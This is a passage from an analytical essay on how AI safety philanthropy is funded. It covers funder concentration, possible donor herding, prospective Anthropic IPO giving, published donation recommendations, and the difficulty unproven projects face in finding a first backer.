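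Recipients' names also need careful matching, because many projects receive money through another charity. In the 2023 list, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was to receive grants for itself, a research collaboration, a China policy group and two parts of a training programme for AI safety researchers. A researcher who matched grants by receiving charity would treat all of these as one recipient and overstate the overlap. A yes-or-no comparison also gives a $5,000 recommendation for one policy institute the same weight as $893,000 for the Center for AI Safety.

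#### Coefficient and SFF

A better test would use the order of grants. Manifund's Trace database, launched in August 2026, covers more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, with dated entries going back to 2007. A researcher could compare all organizations that got their first Coefficient grant in a given year with similar ones that got theirs a year or two later. If SFF's support rises soon after the first Coefficient grant, but not for the organizations still waiting, SFF may be responding to Coefficient. Later grantees are a better comparison than organizations Coefficient never funded, because Coefficient eventually judged them worth supporting too.

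The timing could still mislead if both funders were responding to the same good news, one faster than the other. Publication delays could help distinguish this from copying, because Coefficient adds some grants to its database well after making them. If other donors' gifts increase when a grant becomes public, copying is a likely explanation. If they increase months earlier, the donors probably had the same evidence, unless they heard about the grant privately.

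Private information is a serious problem in such a small field, so this test would work better for ordinary donors than for SFF. Funders also share people. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, as is Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the recommendation posts. AISTOF's founder sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. When two funders choose the same project, one person may have recommended it to both. The years before 2026 are the most useful for comparing Coefficient with SFF, since Moskovitz now funds almost half of SFF's main round.

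#### Gifts on Manifund

Manifund's own platform shows small donors' giving in more detail, because proposals and gifts are public. About 167 projects there received money between January and October 2026. AISTOF gave $2.77 million in 28 grants over that period, 39% of the $7.05 million that all donors gave on the site. A researcher could check whether other people's gifts to a project speed up after AISTOF's grant appears, and compare them with gifts to projects of the same age and size that AISTOF didn't support.

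The answer would still be uncertain, because AISTOF may notice projects just as they become popular. Other claims about follow-on money have the same weakness. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organizations and gives them early funding, reports that the 30 organizations and companies it helped launch have raised $500 million from others. Its support may have attracted some of that money, or Halcyon may be good at finding founders who would have raised it anyway.

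An experiment could show whether early gifts attract other donors to projects like those on Manifund. A funder with more good proposals than money could choose by lottery which ones get an early public gift, then compare how many in each group attract other donors. Van de Rijt and his co-authors ran a similar experiment on Kickstarter. The funder would need about 97 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share that attract other donors. That is feasible within a year or two on a platform of Manifund's size, though detecting a smaller effect would require many more projects. The funder could also make half of the early gifts anonymous. If only gifts from a well-known name attracted other donors, the giver's reputation would explain the effect better than the project already having some money.

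Grantmaking.ai's first round, which closed in July 2026, came close to providing a useful comparison of funded and unfunded projects. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 33 received money. If most of the 33 were among those 91, nearly 60 endorsed projects got nothing, and a researcher could follow both groups. The comparison would be weaker than one based on a lottery, because the funder presumably picked the projects it liked best.

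### New money from Anthropic

The figures for 2026 will soon be out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares for $83 each on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and began trading on the stock market the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money connected with the company, all valued below at $83 a share.

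| Source | Approximate value | When the money could become available |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Some around mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |

The founders' pledges are the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients. Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they could give to charities directly or through private foundations and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that lets the donor recommend recipients later. It has no annual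 payout requirement, so pledged shares could stay there for years.

Employees are likely to give sooner. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. A lockup bars most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about 17 May 2027. It could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results.

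Some money may arrive before then. A filing from 10 November would let a group made up mainly of current and former staff sell up to a tenth of its locked-up shares from the first trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). Other restricted shares could follow in stages between mid-December and early February. But most of the employees' money will miss the 2026 giving season, because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

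Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic says much of its safety research will stay inside the company and the Public Benefit Fund is meant for other kinds of giving. The company has mentioned helping with AI's effects on jobs as one use. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for gifts from employees. Still, a small fraction would be enough to change the field. If 5% of the employees' $66 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $330 million a year from them, more than any funder except Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

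#### Whether concentration rises or falls

If this $330 million were added to the expected total for 2026 and the donors all let Coefficient choose for them, Coefficient's share would rise from 54% to 61% and the index from 0.33 to 0.40. If the donors instead set up 20 new funders of equal size, Coefficient's share would fall to 46% and the index to 0.24.

Whether the second outcome is healthier depends on how the 20 new funders choose. If they all consult the same recommendation post and support the same five organizations, the field will gain many funders but hardly any independent judgement. Money would become more concentrated among recipients even as it became less concentrated among funders.

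A shortage of advisers makes this more likely. By Manifund's estimates, the 13 funders have about 140 full-time AI safety staff, including people in operations, and 75 of them work at Coefficient. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and about half take part in its donation programme. Most of them may not want advice about AI safety, but even a few hundred could overwhelm the advisers. Longview offers its advisory service to donors who give at least $1 million a year. Coefficient is expanding its service for major philanthropists, and appointed someone to lead that work in October. New donors who want help could therefore end up with the same few advisers, and those who can't get it may look at what the large funders support.

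Pollard reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the organization to grow but not to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". He may be right, since many of the new donors work on AI themselves. They can read a technical proposal and may know the researchers who wrote it, so they have better private signals than most donors. They would therefore depend less on advisers and be better able to notice when a popular organization is doing poor work. But colleagues hear the same gossip and may share their employer's view of what makes AI safe, so two thousand such donors would bring far fewer than two thousand independent opinions.

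Giving at the same time could reduce herding a little, because employees who donate in the same few weeks of spring 2027 will not see most of each other's gifts before choosing. This is close to Banerjee's remedy of hiding early choices, though employees will still see Coefficient's past grants and last year's recommendation posts. The lockups also keep the founders, whose gifts will attract the most attention, from giving most of their shares until after many employees have been able to choose. The founders could undo this benefit by announcing their favourite organizations early. Donor-advised funds could reduce or increase herding, because a donor who waits has more time both to investigate and to watch what everyone else does.

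Whatever these donors choose, they all depend on the price of one company's shares for their wealth. The news site TechCrunch estimated the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and match at $156 billion on the first day of trading. Two trading days later, by Canelakes's calculation, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014.

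This dependence is the main worry in Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then rely on money that rises and falls with those companies' valuations. A grantee with 50 donors from Anthropic could lose many of them in the same month if the share price collapsed. In the grant records, this would look just like herding, even if none of the 50 knew what the others had done.

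## What recommenders, donors and grantees report

Grant records leave out donors' reasons, but some people who recommend, give or receive AI safety money have written about theirs. These accounts hint at who influenced whom. But few people write them, and many of the writers have friends, employers or projects that depend on the same money.

### How much the recommenders checked

For the yearly comparisons that ended in 2021, Larks read the research each organization had produced that year, compared it with the organization's budget, and checked financial reserves to judge how urgently each one needed money. A reader who had been considering the same question called *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2016) enormously helpful. In one comparison, Larks admitted to having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and said the weighing of output against resources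 was subjective. The website Giving Compass shared that comparison with general donors.

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later survey of the field, says its main purpose was not to direct donations, whereas Larks's was. It suggests that grateful readers give to Manifund, the LTFF or the research training programme MATS, or to Lightspeed if they have a lot of money, because specialists in giving money away offer their services for free. Readers looking for advice on individual projects are therefore advised to defer to specialists.

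In December 2024, someone who had just been an SFF evaluator posted a list of donation ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum. The evaluator declined to make a blanket recommendation and told readers to ask the organizations for more information and other people for criticism. Readers in a hurry, the evaluator said, could follow the suggestions of Open Philanthropy's staff or give to Longview's fund. The evaluator also pointed to SFF's list of projects that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger, but warned that SFF had put less thought into that list. This is a drawback for other donors, because the projects SFF would have funded next are the ones they need to know about.

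Michael Dickens publishes long explanations of his own giving. For *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he reviewed 28 organizations, mostly AI policy groups. He spent an hour or two on each and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate. He did not show the organizations his verdicts before publishing them. He considered himself unqualified and would have preferred to defer to an expert grantmaker, but found none that suited him. Most grantmakers focused on technical research. Founders Pledge did recommend policy groups, but three of its seven picks were the three organizations Dickens liked least. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he was even more convinced that he had been right not to defer.

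Dickens also had a rule of thumb in 2024 to avoid anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it had bad judgement on AI policy. He was still using a large funder's choices as evidence, but as evidence against the organizations it funded. If many donors adopted this rule, they would all avoid the same organizations, and if Open Philanthropy's judgement was better than Dickens believed, they would all make the same mistake.

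Mowshowitz wrote the longest lists. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) drew on his second round as an SFF evaluator, and the 2025 edition added what he learned in a third. He spent more hours on both rounds than SFF required but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. He told readers to assume that no organization had received the attention it deserved, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. He gave each organization a confidence level and a rough estimate of how much more money it could use.

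He advises people giving an amount that is large for them to do proportionate research, and people giving a small amount to check only as much as is worth their time. He told everyone to ignore his opinion, and anybody else's, about which causes and strategies matter. In 2025 he also warned against leaving too many decisions to large institutions, including those of effective altruism, and suggested comparing notes with trusted individuals instead.

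He silently left out of his lists the organizations he considered a poor use of extra money and those he thought his honest opinion would not help. He left out others because they asked him to or because he ran out of time. A reader therefore can't tell whether he rejected a missing organization or never evaluated it. In cascade theory, published reasons help later donors correct a mistake, but he keeps his negative reasons private.

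Mowshowitz's Giving Tuesday post of December 2026 was shorter and opened with a fundraising letter from his own think tank, Balsa Research. Balsa mainly works to repeal an American shipping law. Donors who want the full list this season have to use the 2025 edition, and he had warned that its funding estimates might be out of date by the time anyone read them.

### Where the lists agree and differ

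Dickens and the SFF evaluator published their 2024 posts within weeks of each other. Both considered these six organizations:

| Organization | SFF evaluator's comment | Dickens's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Could use more than SFF gave | Good, but already has enough money |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue | Faces a major shortfall | Would fund with a bigger budget |
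| Manifund | Its regrantors could use more money | Would fund with a much bigger budget |
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Computing costs are growing fast | Might fund with a much bigger budget |
| Simon Institute, which works on United Nations policy | Worth considering for donors outside the US | Might fund with a much bigger budget |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank | Worth considering for donors outside the US | Would not fund |

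None of Dickens's five favourites was among the evaluator's concrete suggestions. The five were the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests ways of explaining AI risk to the public; PauseAI US, which organizes protests; the Center for AI Policy and Palisade Research, which both try to persuade American policymakers; and MIRI.

Much of this difference comes from Dickens's doubt that technical research will make AI safe in time, which leads him to prefer advocacy for laws that slow AI down. He roughly estimated that policy work is three times as cost-effective as research, but other plausible assumptions could reverse the result or raise the ratio above 1,000. He had also chosen policy before he made the estimate. A donor who is more hopeful about research could agree with him about every individual group and still give elsewhere.

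The two also disagreed on matters of fact. The evaluator thought the Center for AI Safety could use more money, while Dickens thought it had enough. The evaluator described the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as a leading think tank. Dickens skimmed a few of its reports, discussed two of them in detail, and was 75% confident that they were not good.

Readers also disagreed with Dickens. One commenter on his 2024 post argued that donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good and that he should at least give to its sister organization, PauseAI Global. Dickens had planned to give PauseAI US $30,000 that year and planned to give it $40,000 in 2025. The comment changed his mind only briefly, if at all, but it gave readers of his recommendation contrary evidence.

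So the posts don't all repeat one opinion, though Lightcone comes closest to being a shared favourite. Mowshowitz thought it worthy of support in 2024 and made it his top pick in any category in 2025. The popular blog Astral Codex Ten mentioned Lightcone's fundraisers in *Open Thread 359* and *Open Thread 413*. The earlier thread only included Lightcone among fundraisers the writer had heard about, so such mentions can look like stronger endorsements than they are.

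### How one judgement reaches donors several times

The people who praise Lightcone are only partly independent of one another, so a donor who hears from several of them could count some of the same evidence more than once. Eyster and Rabin studied this mistake.

Mowshowitz was an SFF evaluator in 2024, as was the person who wrote the December 2024 post, so they had seen many of the same applications. Mowshowitz evaluated for SFF again in 2025 and is now an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. A project that impresses him could get an SFF grant, a place on his list and a grant through Lightcone Commons. A small donor who sees all three may think that three separate groups have approved it.

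Lightcone Infrastructure also runs some of the channels through which donors learn about projects. According to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, the nonprofit helped develop the software that SFF and Lightspeed used to distribute more than $100 million. Its new platform takes applications from Manifund, the LTFF and Brooks's grantmaking.ai. This saves applicants work, but several funders may read the same pitch as a result.

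The people who recommend Lightcone often know it well. Mowshowitz disclosed that he has long-standing relationships with everyone involved, that his writing appears on LessWrong, and that he sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organization. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of his praise comes from inside knowledge and how much from friendship.

A gift can also look like copying when it isn't. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes a $100,000 gift to Lightcone, made largely out of respect for the thinking and judgement of Oliver Habryka, one of its leaders. SFF ended up matching the gift, so the two funders appear in the grant records to have acted together, but by the donor's account, the donor hadn't known that SFF would match it. The same donor gave $50,000 to a research group called Alignment of Complex Systems out of respect for the thinking of Jan Kulveit, one of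 its researchers. In both cases the donor deferred to the people who would spend the money, not to another funder.

Dickens also published his opinions in two places. He repeated the verdicts from his original post in comments on the Manifund proposals of the Center for AI Policy and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He linked to the post both times, so a careful reader could tell that the comment and the post were one opinion.

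Opinions were harder to keep separate on GiveWiki, the site that ranked AI safety projects. It combined the gifts of about 220 donors to 88 projects and gave more weight to donors whose earlier choices had turned out well. Only 36 donors supplied their own records. Most of the data came from public sources, including the grant lists of Open Philanthropy, SFF and EA Funds.

GiveWiki acknowledged that its top three projects were basically the ones popular with grantmakers close to effective altruism. Those three scored 212 or 213, while three others with little or no support from such grantmakers scored 209, less than 2% lower. If the donors who most wanted an independent ranking gave to the top project, they would have followed the large funders, with hardly any reason in the scores to prefer that project.

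### Do the posts move money?

One reader wrote that the December 2024 post had "convinced me to sell $200,000 more OpenAI shares" than they otherwise would have, to have more money to donate quickly. This unusually specific claim concerns the amount and timing of the reader's giving. The reader didn't name any recipients, so we can't tell whether the money went to organizations on the list.

A donor who commented on Dickens's 2025 post had given away almost $30,000 in a year. About 70% of it, or $21,000, went to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade. The donor said Dickens's posts had inspired a large part of these gifts, but was unsure where the money would have gone without them. Dickens's own largest gifts went to PauseAI US, so the donor seems to have used his reviews without copying his choice.

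The donors who wanted to follow GiveWiki's ranking had only stated an intention. When their combined budget was $614,401, GiveWiki guessed that a user who influenced the ranking by registering past donations might move a fraction of that sum, probably less than 10%, to a better project. The total is a good measure of demand for advice, but people who want to consult a ranking may still ignore it.

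Mowshowitz's lists contain a more ambiguous case. In 2024 he praised the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, and estimated that it could use between $250,000 and $2 million. A year later he still praised it but wrote that it needed no more money for now because it had received private donations and an SFF grant. His readers may have supplied some of the private money, and his own recommendation may have contributed to the SFF grant. But the project had also published *AI 2027* in the meantime, a widely read scenario that would have attracted donors without his help.

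A much larger count comes from outside AI safety. In *How to be a good person while crushing our Substack enemies*, Yglesias (2026) reports that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families, told him nearly 2,000 donors had named his newsletter as the reason they gave. They had donated $1.24 million over several years, or roughly $620 each, which made the newsletter the charity's largest source of referrals to date. So a trusted writer can bring in a lot of money from small donors, at least for a charity whose work is easy to explain. A similar count from an AI safety organization would be better evidence than a handful of comments.

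Even a full count would not show what donors would have done otherwise. Some of Yglesias's readers might have found GiveDirectly anyway, and others might have given the same money to another charity. Comments are weaker evidence still, because people who were unmoved by a post have little reason to write one. Donors may also credit a post for a decision they had already made, or forget that a friend first mentioned the organization.

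Such testimony can make it plausible that donors influence one another, but it cannot show a cascade. That would require donors who set aside their own differing impression of an organization because of what others chose, and none of these commenters describes doing so. A recommender could get better evidence of influence by randomly choosing which of several equally good organizations to print in bold, then asking each organization how much it raised.

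### When Good Ventures left

Good Ventures is the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). By the SFF evaluator's account, it supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety in 2024, but had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on problems that would remain if AI obeyed its makers, such as whether digital minds can suffer
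- the rationality community, including MIRI and Lightcone
- outreach to high school students

The evaluator guessed that groups in these areas could now get money from only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic capital. In the 2024 SFF round, they had to be an estimated 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant.

SFF gave out more than $19 million, compared with an initial target of $5 million to $15 million. If other funders had simply followed the largest one, SFF would have left too. The evaluator attributed the increase to the many good opportunities available. The total covers all of SFF's grants, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with Good Ventures. SFF later matched donations to both Lightcone and MIRI.

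Other donors had reason not to see the withdrawal as bad news about the groups. Mowshowitz wrote that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders had found the group highly effective. Lightcone told potential donors that past funders had cut their support because of political or institutional constraints, and that it now relied on individuals. Lightcone had an obvious interest in this explanation, but donors who believed it had no reason to think worse of Lightcone's work because of the lost grants. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what donors would do if a large funder left without giving a reason.

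Some reasons were unclear at the time, and people looked for information even in what an important funder left out. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy staff member tried to correct misconceptions about what the organization funded. A commenter noticed that the post didn't mention Good Ventures at a crucial point, and asked whether this meant the foundation was closed to right-of-centre policy work.

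Open Philanthropy also said that it would recommend strong projects that were a poor fit for Good Ventures to other funders. Those funders declined most of its recommendations, yet the recommendations often led to a project getting funded. Both can be true when a project goes to several funders. For example, if five funders each have an independent 20% chance of accepting a project, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one grant. Open Philanthropy's account is the most direct testimony about copying among large donors, and it suggests that they listen to Open Philanthropy but often disagree with it.

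A project may also lack a grant from the largest funder because it doesn't want one. A commenter who apparently worked at METR said the organization avoided Good Ventures' money so that it wouldn't appear to have a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving has explained that policy groups benefit from funders who suit their political setting. For example, a conservative group may be more persuasive with money from conservatives, and a European group with money from Europeans.

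### Planning around the largest funder

A large funder's opinion can affect an organization before it applies for a grant. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" The adviser works in several fields, so these meetings may not have involved AI safety. He also runs an advisory firm and a fund, both of which would benefit if donors spread their money more widely. But organizations have good reason to ask this question if no other funder could replace Coefficient as their main supporter.

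If they change their plans to suit the answer, one funder's opinion narrows every donor's choices, even though nobody has copied anybody's donation. A small donor comparing five organizations may find that all five have similar plans and conclude that experts agree on what needs doing. She can't see that they dropped other projects because they expected Coefficient to dislike them.

Having many funders creates other pressures. Lightcone Commons describes applicants who approach dozens of funders and reframe their project for each one, though it is promoting its own platform as the solution. Anonymous donors pay Mowshowitz to write full-time, and he says they never try to influence his decisions. He believes people who must keep justifying themselves to funders do worse work because they worry about how others will judge it.

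Some applicants don't learn the reasons for funders' judgments. The Center for AI Policy was Dickens's third choice in 2024, when it was well short of its $1.6 million target for 2025. In a forum discussion, one of its defenders said they had talked and emailed with AI safety donors several times and learned only that the donors considered the centre less valuable than their other options. The defender could not tell from this whether the donors had each found the same fault or had heard about it from one another. Another participant replied that funding can't become more diverse if everyone follows the large funders without understanding their motives.

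## Projects that outsiders find hard to judge

The Center for AI Policy at least knew that donors had considered it and preferred other options, but many projects are never considered at all. The risk of being overlooked is greatest for illegible projects, whose merit outsiders can't easily check, such as a new group run by people nobody has heard of.

A donor who can't judge such a project will look for somebody else's endorsement. If she finds none, she may take that as a bad sign and give elsewhere, and the next donor may do the same. This can happen without any funder rejecting the project, because it lacks a first backer whose support would have made others take a closer look.

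### How silence lowers a donor's estimate

Suppose there are 100 legible projects and 100 illegible ones, and half of each group are good. Funders can judge the legible projects fairly well, but they know little about the illegible ones and back few of them. A donor then meets the people behind a project with no public backer and forms a favourable impression. Her impressions are right 70% of the time.

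| | Legible projects | Illegible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects with a public backer | 80% | 20% |
| Bad projects with a public backer | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that a project without a backer is good | 22% | 47% |
| The same chance after a favourable impression | 40% | 67% |

If she didn't know whether anyone else had given, she would be 70% confident in either kind of project. Learning that a legible project has no backer should lower her confidence to 40%, because most good legible projects have one. For an illegible project, her confidence should fall only to 67%, because even most good illegible projects have no backer.

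A donor makes a mistake if she reads silence about a hard-to-judge project the way she would read silence about an easy-to-judge one. Suppose a good project does 10 units of good per dollar, a bad one does none, and an established organization would do 5. She should then back the project if she is more than 50% confident that it is good. If she reads the silence correctly, she is 67% confident and gives. If she makes the mistake, she is only 40% confident and doesn't. If five donors all have favourable impressions and all make this mistake, none of them gives. If they had pooled their impressions, they would have been 95% confident, even while reading too much into the silence.

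One public gift could break the deadlock. If one of the five gives and the next donor infers that she liked what she saw, his confidence rises from 40% to 61%, and he gives too.

The mistake matters less when a project could do an enormous amount of good. If a good project did 20 units of good per dollar, the donor should give even with a 40% chance that the project is good. EA Funds expects most grants from its Transformative AI Fund to achieve little or nothing and counts on an occasional great success to make up for them, so that fund shouldn't refuse a project just because its chance of success is low.

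Some people do read funders' silence as a bad sign. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* was an appeal for a programme that helps people start doing AI safety research. One commenter on the appeal thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining to support the camp. The commenter had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, had no evidence about its current quality, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. Some people did have objections, and one potential donor who might have filled the funding gap held back because of concerns about an organizer. The commenter's guess was therefore reasonable, but the objections emerged only after a public question.

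A project's lack of funding can also be a reason to donate to it. In the comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a grantee said they had received a small early grant from SFF but nothing from its main process. The grantee thought this should lower people's opinion of the work but raise their estimate of what another donation would achieve. The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose the missing grant lowers a donor's confidence in the project from 70% to 60%. If the project's first dollars would do 10 units of good and dollars added after a large grant would do only 6, her gift is worth 6 units without the grant (60% of 10) and 4.2 with it (70% of 6).

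### Getting a first backer

*How to turn money into AI safety?*, an older forum post, says that a new organization needs credentials, previous work and a reputation among respected experts before it gets its first grant. If so, new groups can only start when researchers join an existing organization, earn a reputation there and leave to found their own. Someone without a reputation who sees an obvious gap can't easily fill it.

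Funders often work like this for practical reasons. A grantmaker can judge someone with familiar credentials or mutual friends much faster than a stranger. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund other researchers. It explained on its *Grantmaking* page that it had too little capacity to evaluate applicants and considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. At SFF, a project can guarantee itself a place in the main round by first winning a quick grant from one of about 40 people with their own budgets. According to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant.

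Research that is hard to judge can get funded when trusted people vouch for it. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF granted $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of how to align AI (Bergal, Zhang et al., 2023). Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with her technically dense work and hadn't found anyone who could explain it simply. He relied largely on good references and her comments in other discussions.

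According to Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Kosoy was later one of two respected researchers who endorsed the research plan behind Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave the team $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient. A few people who understood the work, or trusted someone who did, were enough to get Timaeus started. A team with an equally good plan but without those connections might have received nothing.

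Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists more cases. Neuronpedia, which builds tools for looking inside AI models, got its first $2,500 from regrantors and later received money from the LTFF, SFF and AISTOF. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, was a part-time operation with a $35,000 annual budget when regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff and support from Macroscopic and Coefficient.

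Manifund chose these successes for an appeal for donations, so they don't show how often a first grant leads to anything. It also values the Timaeus grant by how much money came later, and calculates that the $143,000 has grown 53-fold. This measure is a poor guide if funders herd, because a project that became popular for no good reason would score as well as one that deserved it. The Kickstarter experiment is better evidence that first gifts attract others. Many projects in it that got no gift from the researchers still found a backer, so a project without early gifts is less likely to succeed but still can.

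### Mowshowitz's case for local knowledge

Mowshowitz believes that the best places to give are where a donor has local knowledge. If she knows people doing great work that others can't assess, she can fund it and show others that somebody trusts these people. The harder the work is for others to understand, or to fit into a big funder's mission, the more eager she should be to fund it, as long as she understands it herself. Her gift is then more likely to pay for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and she avoids joining a cascade.

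His main reason is adverse selection, the tendency for what others leave behind to be worse than average. The best legible projects probably have funding already. The legible projects that still need money are the ones other funders saw and chose not to fund fully. In the example above, 50% of all legible projects were good, but only 22% of those without a backer were. Among illegible projects, the share fell only from 50% to 47%.

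This depends on funders having enough money for the good projects they recognize. Suppose they run out halfway, so that only 40% of the good legible projects and 15% of the bad ones have a backer. Then 41% of the remaining legible projects are good, almost the same share as among the illegible ones. Mowshowitz's experience suggests that funders do run short. He reports that SFF received more high-quality applications in 2025 than before, and that many applicants were outgrowing its ability to support them. His list includes well-known organizations that he thought could use more than $2 million each even after SFF's grants. A donor without local knowledge can therefore find good uses for her money among well-known projects.

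A lack of funding is still evidence against an illegible project, but it is weak evidence if funders hardly looked and strong evidence if they did. If the donor who is 70% confident after her own meeting learns that no funder had heard of the project, she should stay at 70%. If she learns that two funders as perceptive as she is each met the team and declined based on their own view of it, she should drop to 30%. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction when he calls it "a great trade" to fund something that others missed because they didn't know about it.

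So the donor has to find out why others didn't give. She can ask the project's team where they applied, who read the application and what the readers said. Funders' reasons may have little to do with the project's quality. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, which announced awards from the blog's grants programme for AI and many other fields, told unsuccessful applicants that in some cases the programme hadn't found anyone qualified to evaluate their work. Four years later, the programme funded 42 of 654 applications. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explained that many of the others had great ideas, but that some had been impossible to evaluate in enough depth, some involved conflicts of interest, and for some there wasn't enough money.

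Whether a project is refused can also depend on when it applies. The LTFF raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standards. A project refused in 2023 might therefore have been funded if it had applied a year earlier.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, warned readers not to treat a refusal from the fund as a sign that Open Philanthropy was less likely to support the applicant. Outsiders could also easily have thought that some of the fund's grantees had no backer, because 52 of its 327 grantees in that period asked it not to report publicly on their grants.

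Local knowledge can also mislead a donor. The people whose work she understands best are often her friends, and she may trust her own impression too much, like the dissenters in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments. A project's team may also give too favorable an account of why others turned it down. Funders sometimes refuse a project because it could do harm. Astral Codex Ten, for example, turned down some applications because a reviewer feared that terrorists, dictators or companies building more powerful AI could misuse the results. If 50 donors consider a harmful project, it will be funded if just one of them is too optimistic about it. When a project could do serious damage, even a donor who knows the team well should find out what worried the others before she gives.

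### Is there less money for small, unproven projects?

The LTFF was for years the best-known source of small grants for unproven AI safety projects. Manifund estimates that the LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants over 16 months, or about 245 a year, so the peak was higher than Manifund's range suggests. Other programmes have since grown.

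| Programme | Period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | January 2022 – April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | $37,000 |
| LTFF | 2025 | 20 | $1.2 million | $60,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | January – October 2026 | 1,249 | $9.1 million | $7,300 |
| Manifund | January – October 2026 | about 167 projects | $7.1 million | $42,000 |
| Grantmaking.ai | One round in 2026 | 33 | $1 million | $30,000 |

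BlueDot has made 1,276 grants, all but 27 of them since the start of 2026. In ten months it made more grants than the LTFF had in nine years. *Closing the LTFF* mentions that other funders now run large programmes of small grants. So the decline of the LTFF doesn't mean small grants have become scarce. The decline isn't evidence of herding either, since the managers left for their own reasons.

BlueDot's average grant is only a fifth of what the LTFF's used to be. People can apply to BlueDot for up to $20,000 in 15 minutes, which may be enough to try out an idea but not to spend a year on a difficult theory. BlueDot also offers new organizations $20,000 to $200,000, but it doesn't publish how many of these grants it has made. Its figures include biosecurity as well as AI. If a funding gap remains, it is probably for people who have finished a first small project but are not yet well known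 enough for a large funder. EA Funds sees a similar gap for slightly earlier projects. It believes that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and that many institutions don't make grants that small because evaluating them takes too much time.

Grantmaking.ai wanted to fill this gap with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6%, whereas the LTFF had accepted 37% in 2022 and early 2023. The low acceptance rate is weak evidence of severe neglect because it mostly reflects how many people applied. Grantmaking.ai had $1 million, enough for 33 grants of about $30,000 regardless of the quality of the other 548 applications, 143 of which it screened out.

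The 91 projects that reviewers endorsed are a better measure of unmet need. Funding all of them at the same average grant size would have cost about $2.8 million, so the shortfall was $1.8 million. That was a lot for the applicants, but it is about a thousandth of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Some unsuccessful applicants may find money through Lightcone Commons.

Reaching funders may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of money available. By Manifund's count, only six of the 13 funders accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Most of the others look for projects themselves. Macroscopic can be reached by email but doesn't answer most proposals, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. The share open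 to applicants is somewhat higher than 8%, because Coefficient invites applications for certain kinds of work and in September 2026 began asking for founders of new AI safety organizations. Still, an unknown team has few places to send an idea that funders aren't already looking for.

Manifund's open listings let anyone read a proposal. But visitors can also see when nobody has given to it, and may conclude that others have read it and were not impressed.

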